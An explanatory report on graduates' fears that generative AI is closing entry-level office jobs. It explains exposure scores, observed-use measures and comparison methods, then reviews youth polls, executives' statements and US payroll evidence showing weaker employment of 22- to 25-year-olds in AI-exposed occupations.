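# Graduates' fear that AI is closing entry-level white-collar jobs, and what early labour-market data show

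## Background: the ideas and data needed to read the evidence

Entry-level white-collar work is the office work people do in their first years after leaving education, usually with a degree. A junior analyst looks up figures and drafts reports, a new programmer writes routine code, and much of the rest is checking other people's documents. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model. Such a model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write prose and computer code on request, and is usually called generative AI. Since ChatGPT's release, employment of the youngest workers has weakened in a number of office occupations, and many graduates believe AI is taking the jobs in which careers begin. Economists agree on a good deal of what has happened to these workers but much less on the cause. They disagree largely about how to measure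 which jobs AI can affect and which groups of workers to compare.

### What beginners do, and what AI does well

According to a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), junior roles often consist of routine research, analysis and writing, which AI can now largely do. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, a 2026 paper, likens this kind of work to an apprenticeship. Resetting a password or reviewing a simple contract is worth little each time, but the repetition teaches the judgement that a senior job needs later. Labour economists call these junior positions "ports of entry". Meng and Chen (2026) explain in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* that employers use them to screen people, teach them the firm's routines and build a pool for promotion. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*,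 Ide (2025) treats the arrangement as a bargain in which a novice works for an expert in exchange for learning at the expert's side. She cannot buy the expert's know-how because neither of them could write it into a contract. If the expert no longer needs her labour, she has nothing to offer in exchange.

The usual explanation for why AI would hurt beginners more than senior workers is that they have different kinds of knowledge. Taught (or "codified") knowledge is what textbooks and written procedures contain, such as accounting rules or the grammar of a programming language. Practical (or "tacit") knowledge comes from doing the job. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) defines it as judgement, intuition and skills that people find hard to put into words. Language models learn mostly from text, so they should be stronger on taught knowledge. New graduates have plenty of taught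 knowledge but very little practical knowledge. People with fifteen years' experience in the job have both, so AI is more likely to help them than to replace them.

The evidence for this account is suggestive at best. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of US payroll records, rated occupations on both kinds of knowledge. It inferred taught knowledge mainly from the education a job requires, and practical knowledge mainly from required experience and on-the-job training. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on taught knowledge, and employment of mid-career and senior staff grew faster in occupations that rely heavily on practical knowledge. But the first pattern is not statistically significant once the study controls for the share of graduates in each occupation, so it may apply to graduate jobs in general.

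Workers and managers seem to believe this account. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, surveyed about 9,700 of its users. People with at least 15 years of work experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do alone roughly ten percentage points lower than people in their first year did. Pride in their expertise could also explain this gap, and about 30% of the respondents worked in computing or mathematics. In an experiment in *Will AI Replace Juniors* (2026), managers rated their willingness to use AI instead of hiring another junior on a five-point scale. Their ratings were 0.54 points lower when the tasks called for judgement and knowledge of context than when the tasks were standardised. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that the company's hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement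 relative to technical expertise, while junior technical posts make up a smaller share of hiring. These findings come from a single company that is among the heaviest users of AI.

In early trials of generative AI tools with customer-support agents and professionals doing writing tasks, novices and weaker performers gained the most. Meng and Chen reasonably cite this work as a reason why demand for entrants might hold up, since a tool that quickly makes beginners competent also makes them more worth hiring. But the trials are now dated, because they tested assistants that suggested words to a person who remained in charge of the task. By June 2026, Anthropic described Claude sessions as increasingly made up of long tasks that the system works through by itself, and a firm that can hand over a whole task has less use for a novice, even one equipped with AI.

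The other hopeful argument is about prices, and it has held up better. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues note, higher productivity can raise or cut employment, depending on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. Suppose AI lets a junior analyst write two market reports in the time one used to take, and the price of a report halves. If clients then order three times as many reports, the firm needs 50% more analysts. If they order only 20% more, it needs 40% fewer. The response probably varies a lot between services. More people buy software when it gets cheaper, but a company needs only one set of audited accounts a year, whatever the price.

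### Exposure scores

To test any of this, economists need a list of the jobs that AI can affect, and many still use one from early 2023. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, started from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks about a thousand occupations into some 19,000 tasks. For each task, they asked whether a language model would cut the time a person needs by at least half, at equal quality. A task gets full weight if the model alone would do so, half weight if it would need additional software built around it, and zero otherwise. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with core tasks counting double. Human annotators rated part of the material, while GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated all the tasks. The payroll study uses GPT-4's ratings.

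Take an invented job with ten equally important tasks. A model alone could halve the time for four of them, such as drafting letters and summarising documents. Four more would need added software, perhaps a link to the firm's accounts. The last two, greeting visitors and carrying files across town, stay as they were. The job's exposure is

(4 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) ÷ 10 = 0.6.

This 0.6 does not mean that the job has a 60% chance of disappearing or that AI does 60% of it today. It also does not show whether the time saved will help workers or replace them, so employment in a high-scoring job could rise or fall.

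The score depends heavily on the half weight given to software-dependent tasks. In the invented job, a weight of zero for those tasks would give a score of 0.4, and a weight of one would give 0.8. In *Who Counts as Exposed*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) varied the weight for the whole US economy. Raising it from zero to one increased the number of Americans in occupations scoring above 0.5 from 5.5 million to 74.1 million. They argue that no data can determine the right weight, because it reflects how much credit to give software that does not exist yet.

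Exposure scores also depend on which model rates the tasks. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models the same British tasks and the same instructions, which set a lower bar, a time saving of 25%. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. Newer models can also give different scores from older ones. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), older models scored tasks about 0.1 lower than their successors did. When Mouchel and colleagues had newer models rate the O\*NET tasks again and fitted the results to actual Claude use, the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

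*Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers*, a column from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, states that "AI exposure scores are not measurements; they are conjecture." That criticism is fair for headlines about the percentage of jobs at risk, but a bit harsh on the employment studies, which mostly rank occupations and compare the top of the ranking with the bottom. Raters agree much more on rankings than on levels. In the British study, any two of the nine raters had a rank correlation of 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. But in one comparison, of job advertisements after adjusting for remote work, Henseke and colleagues found that the choice of rater determined whether the result was positive or negative.

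### Observed use

An alternative is to look at what people do with AI. In its Anthropic Economic Index reports, Anthropic sorts samples of Claude traffic by task. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic used these data in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) to measure observed use for each occupation. A task counts only if the 2023 ratings class it as feasible and it appears often enough in work-related Claude traffic. It gets full weight where Claude does the task (automating use) and half weight where Claude helps a person do it (complementary use). The occupation's figure is the average across its tasks, weighted by the working time each takes.

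If each of the ten tasks in the invented job took equal time, and Claude traffic covered only three of them, two in an automating way and one in a complementary way, observed use would be (1 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.25, compared with an exposure of 0.6. Meng and Chen warn that the half weights in the two measures are unrelated. The half weight in exposure accounts for missing software, while the one in observed use accounts for human involvement.

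Actual gaps are about this large or larger. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in principle speed up 94% of the work, while Claude covered 33%. The 2023 ratings class authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen Claude do it. Legal limits, software requirements and the need for human checks can all hold back feasible uses.

The effect of AI on jobs may depend more on whether people use it to automate tasks or to complement their own work than on how much they use it. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) gives "translate this into French" as an example of automating use and "let's write this report together" as an example of complementary use. In that edition of the index, complementary use made up 52% of use on the Claude website, down from 57% a year before. Automating use was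 more common among businesses that connect their own software directly to the model, where Anthropic classed 77% of use as automating in September 2025.

Observed use also has limits, and a low figure is weak evidence that AI cannot do a job. The data cover only one company's customers, so a law firm that relies on a specialised legal service isn't counted. The measure also isn't an independent check on the 2023 ratings, because it uses them as a filter.

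### Comparing groups over time

With occupations sorted, the next step is to compare them. Each number below is invented.

| Employment | 2018 | 2022 | 2026 | Change, 2022 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, exposed jobs | 1,050 | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |
| Aged 22–25, other jobs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | +10% |
| Aged 35–49, exposed jobs | 950 | 1,000 | 1,050 | +5% |
| Aged 35–49, other jobs | 950 | 1,000 | 1,080 | +8% |

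If employment of young workers in exposed jobs falls 10%, from 1,000 to 900, that alone is weak evidence that AI was the cause, since a recession could have reduced employment of all young workers by 10%. A difference-in-differences compares the change in the exposed group with the change in a comparison group. If the comparison group grew 10%, the difference is −10 minus +10, or −20 percentage points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the same comparison as a kept-pace gap, our term for how far the exposed group is below the level it would have reached by growing as fast as the comparison group. In this example that level is 1,100, so the actual level of 900 is 18% lower.

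Perhaps exposed jobs were simply doing badly at every age. The older workers serve as a check. Their difference-in-differences is +5 minus +8, or −3 points, and subtracting it from the young workers' −20 gives a triple difference of −17 points. Meng and Chen make the calculation with logarithms, which turn ratios into differences:

R = (log young exposed − log young other) − (log older exposed − log older other).

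In the table, R falls from zero in 2022 to about −0.17 by 2026. This means that the ratio of exposed to other employment for the young fell 16% relative to the same ratio for older workers. R can be negative even if young people lost no jobs, for example if their exposed jobs held steady while all other employment grew.

The subtraction removes any shock that affects exposed jobs equally at all ages, or young workers equally in all jobs. It cannot remove a shock that falls particularly on young people in exposed jobs. Economists call a rival cause like this, which affects the same jobs at the same time, a confounder. The two leading candidates are the rise in US interest rates that began in March 2022 and the spread of remote work, which may have made beginners harder to train.

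The 2018 column shows another hazard, a pre-trend. Between 2018 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any effect, young employment in exposed jobs fell by about 5%, while employment in the other young group stayed flat. If that decline had continued at the same pace, it would account for roughly 5 of the later 20 points. But if it was only the end of a pandemic boom, it should have stopped by itself, leaving all 20 points to be explained. Real US data contain a similar divergence around the pandemic, so the question is still unresolved.

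Researchers usually deal with confounders by controlling for them, which means comparing occupations that are similar in, say, interest-rate sensitivity or the share of graduates. But if AI affects certain jobs because they rely on the taught knowledge that a degree certifies, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect along with the confounder. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat their estimates with and without that control as the two ends of a range.

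### Why slow hiring hits entrants first

Entrants depend on new hiring in a bad year, while experienced workers can keep the jobs they have. A hypothetical company has 400 employees aged 22 to 25, a hundred at each age. It hires a hundred 22-year-olds a year, and nobody ever leaves. If it halves its intake, four years later it will have 200 employees in that age band, a fall of 50%, even though it has dismissed nobody and its older workforce has kept growing as people turned 26. The fall would be the same whether managers cut hiring because of AI, expensive credit or a poor sales forecast.

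The United States has had something like this on a national scale. In a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market, firms keep their staff and recruit few new ones. William Rodgers and Alice Kassens, in the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), find that pattern from April 2023 onward. By December 2025 the share of 18- to 24-year-olds in work had fallen by 2.2 percentage points, while the share among people aged 25 to 64 had risen slightly. They attribute most of the young workers' loss to the general decline in job openings, and a sizeable part to rising demand for AI jobs. They measure that demand by counting job advertisements that ask for AI skills, which does not capture firms that let AI do a junior's work.

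Companies' own accounts match this description. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 businesses that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring.

A general hiring freeze could produce an apparent link with AI exposure. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, within the age band that researchers watch. In less exposed jobs, many 23-year-olds have been on the payroll for years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this objection to their own work, and answer that they see a similar divergence in jobs that need no degree and among workers aged 18 to 21. This answer is somewhat convincing, though their sample of the younger group is smaller and its numbers fluctuate more.

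This is why many studies count hires (people starting jobs) and separations (people leaving them) separately. Meng and Chen point out that a hiring freeze, a policy of not replacing leavers and a round of layoffs can all shrink a young workforce by the same amount, with very different consequences for the workers. A fall in hires does not rule out dismissals, since a recession can bring both at once. A separation rate that has not risen is better evidence against a wave of dismissals, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the rate fell among young workers in the most exposed occupations. Neither rate helps much in distinguishing the effects of AI from those of a weak economy, since both can affect hiring first.

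### Five kinds of records

Much of the disagreement between studies goes back to the records they use.

| Records | What researchers see | How fast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payrolls (the payroll processor ADP) | Age, job title, base pay, hires and separations at client firms | Monthly, about two months behind | Only the processor's clients, who tend to be large firms |
| Online résumés (profiles on professional networks) | Individual careers, employers and seniority | As people update their profiles | People choose whether to post and what to report |
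| Job advertisements (the data firm Lightcast) | Skills and tasks that employers ask for | Monthly or faster | An advertisement is not a hire |
| Government employer records (the Quarterly Workforce Indicators) | Employment, hires, separations and new hires' earnings, by age, industry and state | Quarterly, more than six months behind | Industry, but no occupation |
| Household surveys (the Current Population Survey) | Work, unemployment, education and occupation, including people without jobs | Monthly, within weeks | Few respondents in any one age group and occupation |

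The payroll sample is the most detailed of these on this question, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Job titles are missing for about 30% of them, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues fill in what they can from the same worker's other records. Their main sample also keeps only firms present throughout the period, so it excludes jobs at new companies. Job advertisements have become harder to interpret because AI can lead employers to post more openings that they have less intention of filling.

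Household surveys are the only source in the table that reaches people without a job. But researchers assign unemployed people to exposed or unexposed occupations by their last job, so they can't classify a graduate looking for a first job. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic note that would-be entrants may also give up looking or return to study, in which case the survey doesn't count them as unemployed. The survey's monthly series is also missing October 2025, when nobody collected the data.

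The government employer records cover enough workers, but researchers have to estimate an industry's exposure from the mix of occupations it employs. A 23-year-old cook in an insurance company's canteen therefore counts as a young worker in an exposed industry.

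## What graduates fear, and where the fear came from

Nearly three quarters of young Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs, and a smaller majority see it as a threat to their own prospects. About a quarter believe that they or someone they know has already lost a job to it. These are separate beliefs, since a person can expect fewer jobs nationally without fearing for her own prospects, and can expect both without knowing anyone who has lost a job to AI. Most of the polls cover young adults with and without degrees, so they are only a rough guide to what graduates think.

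### Their own prospects

The Institute of Politics at Harvard Kennedy School, which has polled young Americans since 2000, questioned 2,040 people aged 18 to 29 between 3 and 7 November 2025 for its *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2025). It asked how much of a threat, if any, AI was "to your job prospects". In all, 59% saw AI as a threat, with 26% calling it major and 33% minor. Another 23% saw no threat and 16% didn't know. On the same scale, 48% saw outsourcing to other countries as a threat, and 31% saw immigration as one.

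The 59% makes the fear look stronger than it was, because more than half of these people called the threat "minor". Only slightly more people called AI a major threat than said the same of outsourcing, 26% to 22%. Jobs also ranked fairly low among economic worries. Asked which economic issue the government should address first, 37% chose inflation and 10% chose jobs.

The same poll asked whether AI would create more opportunities "for you" or take more away, and 44% expected to lose opportunities while 14% expected to gain them. Harvard IOP's *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025) breaks the answers down by education. Among college graduates, 49% expected to lose opportunities, compared with 42% of people who had no degree and were not in college. Graduates were also more likely to expect gains (18% against 11%), so part of the difference may be that more of them had made up their minds. If the fear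 came mainly from knowing that AI is good at office work, the gap between graduates and people who work in shops or on building sites would probably be wider.

The spring 2026 edition of Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* is less useful on AI, but it asked students at four-year colleges how easy it would be for their classmates to find a permanent job. Seventy per cent said it would be difficult, and 22% said very difficult. The survey ran from 26 March to 3 April and had 2,018 respondents, but only 342 students answered this question, which gives a margin of error of at least five points. The question referred to "the current state of the economy" and did not mention AI, so a student worried about interest rates or tariffs could have given the same answer.

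The latest edition ran from 30 September to 7 October 2026, with 2,024 respondents. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026), 64% said that AI replacing jobs was a serious threat to their long-term financial security. The questions are too different to treat this as a rise from 59% the year before. The 2025 question was about job prospects and allowed people to call the threat minor. The 2026 question was about financial security and described AI as replacing jobs.

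AI was not the top worry in 2026 either. *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* (Peck and Talev, 2026) reports that 79% of respondents saw rising prices as a serious threat to their finances, while 68% said the same of large corporations and 68% of trade wars. For the first time in the poll, more respondents expected to be worse off than their parents (27%) than better off (25%), though the difference is within the margin of error. In autumn 2021, a year before ChatGPT, 39% had expected to be better off and 17% worse off. Betsy Fischer Martin, who directs the institute, said in *Disillusion runs deep among young Americans* (Boles, 2026) that the old route of education, hard work and buying a home looks harder and harder to young people. Many of those who fear AI were probably already pessimistic about money.

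### The country's jobs

The best source on what people expect for the country is Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Pew surveyed 3,488 American adults of all ages from 22 to 28 June 2026 and asked whether AI would lead to more jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, fewer jobs, or not much difference. It had asked the same question in 2024, so the results can be compared.

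| Age | Expected fewer jobs, 2024 | Expected fewer jobs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% |

The youngest group's views shifted the most, but only enough to catch up with those of people aged 30 to 64. Young adults are therefore not unusually gloomy about the total number of jobs. They may differ from older people in that they will be working for more of the next 20 years. Over a period that long, the 73% could turn out to be right even if AI had nothing to do with the weak hiring of the past few years.

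Pew also found that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 31% in 2021 and 47% in 2025, and a majority for the first time. This measures concern about AI in daily life, though some reports treat it as a measure of job fears. Adults under 30 also largely think that AI will make creativity and human connection harder to come by, according to Pew. *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has found the fear among younger workers outside the United States too.

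### What they say has already happened

The *Youth poll* by the news site Axios and the polling firm Generation Lab surveyed 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34 between 29 July and 4 August 2026. It found that 27% believed they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios adds that research suggests the real share of job losses is smaller.

The two are less far apart than they look, because the question covers everyone a respondent knows. Suppose AI had cost one young worker in 200 a job, and each respondent knew 60 other young workers well enough to have heard about it. The chance that at least one of these 61 people had lost a job to AI would be

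1 − 0.995^61 ≈ 26%.

Real job losses cluster in particular firms and circles of friends, which would lower the figure a bit. Even so, a fairly small number of actual cases could produce 27%. There may even have been hardly any, since respondents reported what they believed, and few people see how their employer reached a decision.

Only one of these polls, by the online job marketplace ZipRecruiter (2026), was limited to graduates and students about to graduate. Between 30 January and 16 March 2026, it surveyed 1,500 people who had graduated within the past year and 1,500 who expected to graduate within the next year. Of the recent graduates, 47% said AI had already affected hiring in their field, and 50.6% of the students believed AI would reduce the number of entry-level roles.

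The 47% is a judgement about a whole field, which graduates may base on the news or on their own repeated rejections. It seems somewhat at odds with the same survey's finding that 77.2% of recent graduates found work within three months of graduating, up from 63.3% a year earlier. ZipRecruiter (2026) announced the findings in April under a headline about an improving graduate job market. The company earns its money from recruitment, so it has some reason to prefer that headline.

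But graduates who found work quickly did not necessarily find the work they had studied for. Only 26% said they were on their ideal career path, and about a fifth of those with jobs said they were overqualified. Graduates might settle quickly for other work if AI were closing the better entry-level posts, but they would also do so in any other weak job market.

### Warnings and denials from executives

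The best-known warning came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2025), he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. Unemployment among all US workers was 4.1% in June 2026, so the one-year version of the forecast was wrong, but the longer ones could still prove right.

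Amodei said he spoke out because the makers of AI "have a duty to be honest about what's coming", as Quartz quotes him. He also has a commercial interest, because a firm that believes AI can do a junior's work is more likely to buy Anthropic's models. That is a good reason to treat his warning with caution, though telling governments that your product may cause mass unemployment could also harm its image and invite regulation.

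In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in an essay that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Fortune (2026) described this as in sharp tension with Amodei's warnings, and noted that Amodei's framing had shifted considerably over the previous year. The tension is smaller than Fortune suggests, because McCrory was describing AI's effect so far on overall unemployment, while Amodei was describing what could happen by 2030. Entry-level hiring could also fall a good deal while the national unemployment rate barely moves, since new entrants are a small part of the workforce.

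In March 2026, Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock, told Semafor that that May's graduates might face the highest unemployment rate for their group without a recession. He was speaking at BlackRock's infrastructure summit in Washington, where the company announced a $100 million donation for training in skilled trades. BlackRock owns data centres, which need electricians, so it benefits if more young people take up a trade.

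Fink also used the word "crisis". According to Semafor, he meant that society was not prepared to fill the many jobs AI would create. Fore's *BlackRock CEO Larry Fink warns AI is creating a ‘crisis’* (2026), a Fortune article, presents the crisis in its headline as one for Gen Z workers. A student who saw only the headline would have missed that Fink was also predicting a labour shortage.

The economists Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu collected several other statements for *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026). Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft, wrote in 2026 that he was "especially worried about young people", who would find fewer entry-level openings. Microsoft sells AI tools to offices and is a major investor in OpenAI. Jensen Huang, who runs the AI chipmaker NVIDIA, calls talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense" because he thinks AI increases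 the demand for labour. A public backlash over jobs could hurt NVIDIA's sales.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, thinks firms have blamed AI for job cuts they wanted to make anyway. Until December 2025, he argued, AI was "not actually good enough to do any of the jobs" that firms were cutting. His denial is narrower than Huang's because it covers only cuts made up to the end of 2025 and leaves open whether AI has been good enough since.

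Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now. His remark deserves a little more weight than a forecast because he was admitting he had been wrong, although it also suits an AI company to say this when the public is worried about jobs. All seven men, including McCrory, who works at Anthropic, stand to gain when businesses spend more on AI, yet they disagree, so their interests don't tell us which of them is right.

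Some of the warnings come from people with nothing to sell. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) features three economists who disagree about how much AI has affected entry-level jobs so far: Erik Brynjolfsson, David Deming and Anders Humlum. In July 2026 all three signed an open letter warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and might displace many workers.

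The warnings may have added to the fear, but it started earlier. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 42% in 2023, well before Amodei's interview. It dipped to 39% in 2024, then rose 16 points in two years. Executives became more outspoken in those two years, but the models also got much better and hiring was slow. The polls can't separate these influences.

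Much of the fear seems to be second-hand. In Harvard IOP's autumn 2025 poll, 59% of respondents saw generative AI as a threat to their job prospects, but only 35% said they regularly used it, so at least 24% saw a threat in something they did not regularly use. Few of them are likely to have read the interviews in full. When Harvard IOP asked about main news sources in spring 2026, 34% named social media, podcasts or YouTube, and 4% named any of four large national newspapers.

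### When AI is to blame and when it isn't

Some graduates see possible evidence of AI's effect in their own job searches. NPR interviewed Irene Chang, 21, who graduated from Georgia Tech in May 2026 with a degree in industrial and systems engineering. She estimates that she has sent about 450 applications since September 2025, mostly for entry-level data analyst roles. They led to about 19 interviews and no offers. Jacqueline Kline, 25, has a master's degree in communications from Florida State University and has completed several internships. She has applied for more than 500 entry-level jobs since December. Both think AI may be part of the reason they are struggling to find work. Chang told NPR that entry-level skills are "something that AI can do very efficiently".

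She could well be right, and her explanation is close to Brynjolfsson's argument about taught knowledge. A firm that once hired two junior analysts to clean data and draft reports may now hire one, or none. Chang would never learn of this, because employers don't announce the vacancies they decide not to open. AI could also affect her indirectly. If software companies hire fewer junior programmers, some junior programmers will apply for data analyst jobs instead, and she will face stronger competition even at firms that don't use AI.

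Graduates can also blame something else when AI is responsible. In ZipRecruiter's survey, 66.8% of recent graduates named lack of experience as their biggest obstacle. Employers have always preferred experience, but if they now want three years of it because AI does what a first-year employee used to do, then AI is partly responsible for that obstacle.

People can at least as easily blame AI when something else is the cause. Deming suspects that remote work has done more than AI to put employers off beginners, and a graduate can't tell from a rejection which was responsible. Cyrus Beschloss, the head of Generation Lab, told Axios that with a disruptor as big as AI "it's easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause". Employers can encourage this. Suppose a company hired too many people in 2021 and now has weak sales. Rather than admit that customers are leaving, which may lower its share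 price, it can tell investors that it is cutting jobs because AI has made it more efficient, which sounds modern and well run. An employee who loses her job in these cuts may then tell a pollster in good faith that AI replaced her.

In the remark that Fairlie and Wu quote, Andreessen doesn't say how often firms use AI as a pretext for cutting jobs. His argument also has a gap, because a firm can cut a job before AI can do all of it. If AI saves four analysts a quarter of their time each, three can do the work of four. A firm may also cut posts because it expects AI to be good enough next year. Even if that expectation is wrong, AI would still be the real reason for the cut.

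AI can also make job searches much harder without removing any jobs. A language model can write a tailored cover letter in seconds, so each graduate can apply to far more employers. If 1,000 graduates compete for 600 jobs and each sends 30 applications, employers receive 50 applications per job, and each application has a 2% chance of success. If AI lets each graduate send 150, employers receive 250 per job and the chance falls to 0.4%. In both cases 600 graduates find work, but in the second the average graduate gets about five times as many rejections.

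The difference is large for someone who has sent 450 applications. If each had an independent 2% chance of leading to an offer, she would expect nine offers, and the probability of getting none would be about one in 9,000. At 0.4%, she would expect fewer than two, and the probability of getting none would be about one in six. Real applicants don't all have the same odds, and nobody has shown that AI multiplied applications by five. But a count like Chang's, which would once have suggested a serious problem with the applicant or the market, may now be fairly ordinary bad luck.

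ZipRecruiter's survey partly fits this picture. Recent graduates sent more applications and received fewer offers than the class before them, yet more of them found work within three months. However, ZipRecruiter did not measure how many of the applications AI had written. It also found that entry-level roles made up a smaller share of the jobs on offer, so more competition for each job and fewer openings could both have contributed to the drop in offers.

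An employer with 250 applications for one post is unlikely to read them all, and may use software to rank them or reject most of them before a person looks. A graduate who gets a rejection a few minutes after applying may reasonably feel that a machine kept her from getting the job, but the job still exists and somebody else will get it.

Once anyone can use AI to produce a polished cover letter, employers learn little about an applicant from it and may rely more on work history or personal contacts. If their screening software also favours experience, jobs that once went to 23-year-olds will go to 30-year-olds. Employment of young workers in office jobs would then fall relative to that of older workers, even though AI had not taken over any of the jobs' tasks. In payroll records, this would look much the same as AI replacing beginners.

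## US payroll records: young workers in occupations exposed to AI

If firms are hiring fewer beginners for office work, their payrolls should show it within months. *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, which uses records from the payroll processor ADP, is the most detailed study of this question. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) first released it in August 2025. In their August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as young people's employment in other occupations. They present this as a descriptive finding and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap.

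### The firms and the workers

ADP runs payrolls for companies that together employ more than 26 million people in the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count full-time employees under 70 at firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Keeping the set of firms fixed prevents a new client's existing staff from being counted as new jobs. If an insurer with 2,000 staff moved its payroll to ADP in 2024, a count of all ADP's clients would rise by 2,000 although nobody had hired anyone. For the years before ChatGPT, the researchers use a smaller set of firms with records going back to January 2018.

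ADP's staff match more than 7,000 job titles to government occupation codes. The researchers then rank the occupations by their 2023 exposure ratings and divide them into fifths, which have about the same number of occupations but very different numbers of workers. The employee shares below come from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs. The lab updates the main results every month with a slightly different set of firms. The last column comes from the firms with records since 2018.

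| Fifth of occupations | Common jobs in it | Share of employees, November 2022 | Growth in employment at ages 22–25 to June 2026, compared with the least exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least exposed | Cleaners, warehouse labourers, forklift drivers | 6.4% | – |
| Second | Nursing assistants, welders, restaurant cooks | 13.7% | +3.9 points |
| Third | Registered nurses, shop assistants, lorry drivers | 13.9% | −1.3 points |
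| Fourth | Sales managers, lawyers, financial analysts | 27.7% | −14.5 points |
| Most exposed | Customer service representatives, accountants, software developers | 38.3% | −17.9 points |

The matching of job titles to occupations looks inaccurate in places. The researchers' list of the largest occupations places chief executives above customer service representatives and taxi drivers above registered nurses, which is hard to believe of any large group of American companies. Such errors would mostly make differences between the groups harder to see. Missing job titles matter more for the size of the result. Young employment in the most exposed fifth is 12% below its November 2022 level in the main results, where the researchers fill the gaps, but 8% below when they leave out employees without a title.

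### From two growth rates to 19%

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, there were 89 in the exposed occupations at the end and 110 in the others. The kept-pace gap compares these two numbers:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81, or 19% below.

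The 19% gap reflects both a fall in employment in exposed occupations and growth in less exposed ones, so it does not mean that a fifth of young office workers lost their jobs. Growth in the less exposed occupations accounts for nearly half of the difference between 89 and 110. If employment there had stayed flat, the same fall in exposed jobs would have produced a gap of 11%. Anything that increased demand for young nursing assistants or warehouse workers, such as a labour shortage in hospitals, therefore also widened the gap.

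Total employment of young workers hardly changed because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the fall in more exposed ones. The two most exposed fifths of occupations accounted for about 57% of young workers in November 2022, so an 11% fall there lowered the total by about 6%. Growth of 10% among the remaining 43% raised it by about 4%. The net fall of about 2% matches the payroll records.

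Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses among workers of all ages combined. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of their sample in November 2022, so even a large fall among them barely changes the total. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%, so the weakness among young workers does not seem to extend to this age group.

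In the last column of the table, growth is statistically indistinguishable across the first three fifths, then drops 13 points between the third and the fourth. If AI were reducing employment in proportion to exposure, growth should get steadily worse from each fifth to the next. The drop comes roughly where the list passes from care, shop and manual work to office work, so the ratings may do little more than separate office jobs from other jobs. In that case, anything that hurt young office workers would produce the same pattern.

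The researchers also tried five other exposure measures, and on each one, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10% to 13%. This suggests that the decline isn't due to quirks in the 2023 ratings. However, one of the five measures dates from 2018 and rates suitability for machine learning in general, while another concerns programs that generate images. Since such different measures produce similar results, they are probably all identifying office work.

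The gap has kept growing, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. It grew by about half a percentage point a month over the 32 months to July 2025 and slightly less over the next 11, so it was not accelerating even though AI systems improved a great deal in the second period. Firms may be slow to reorganise their work around new tools.

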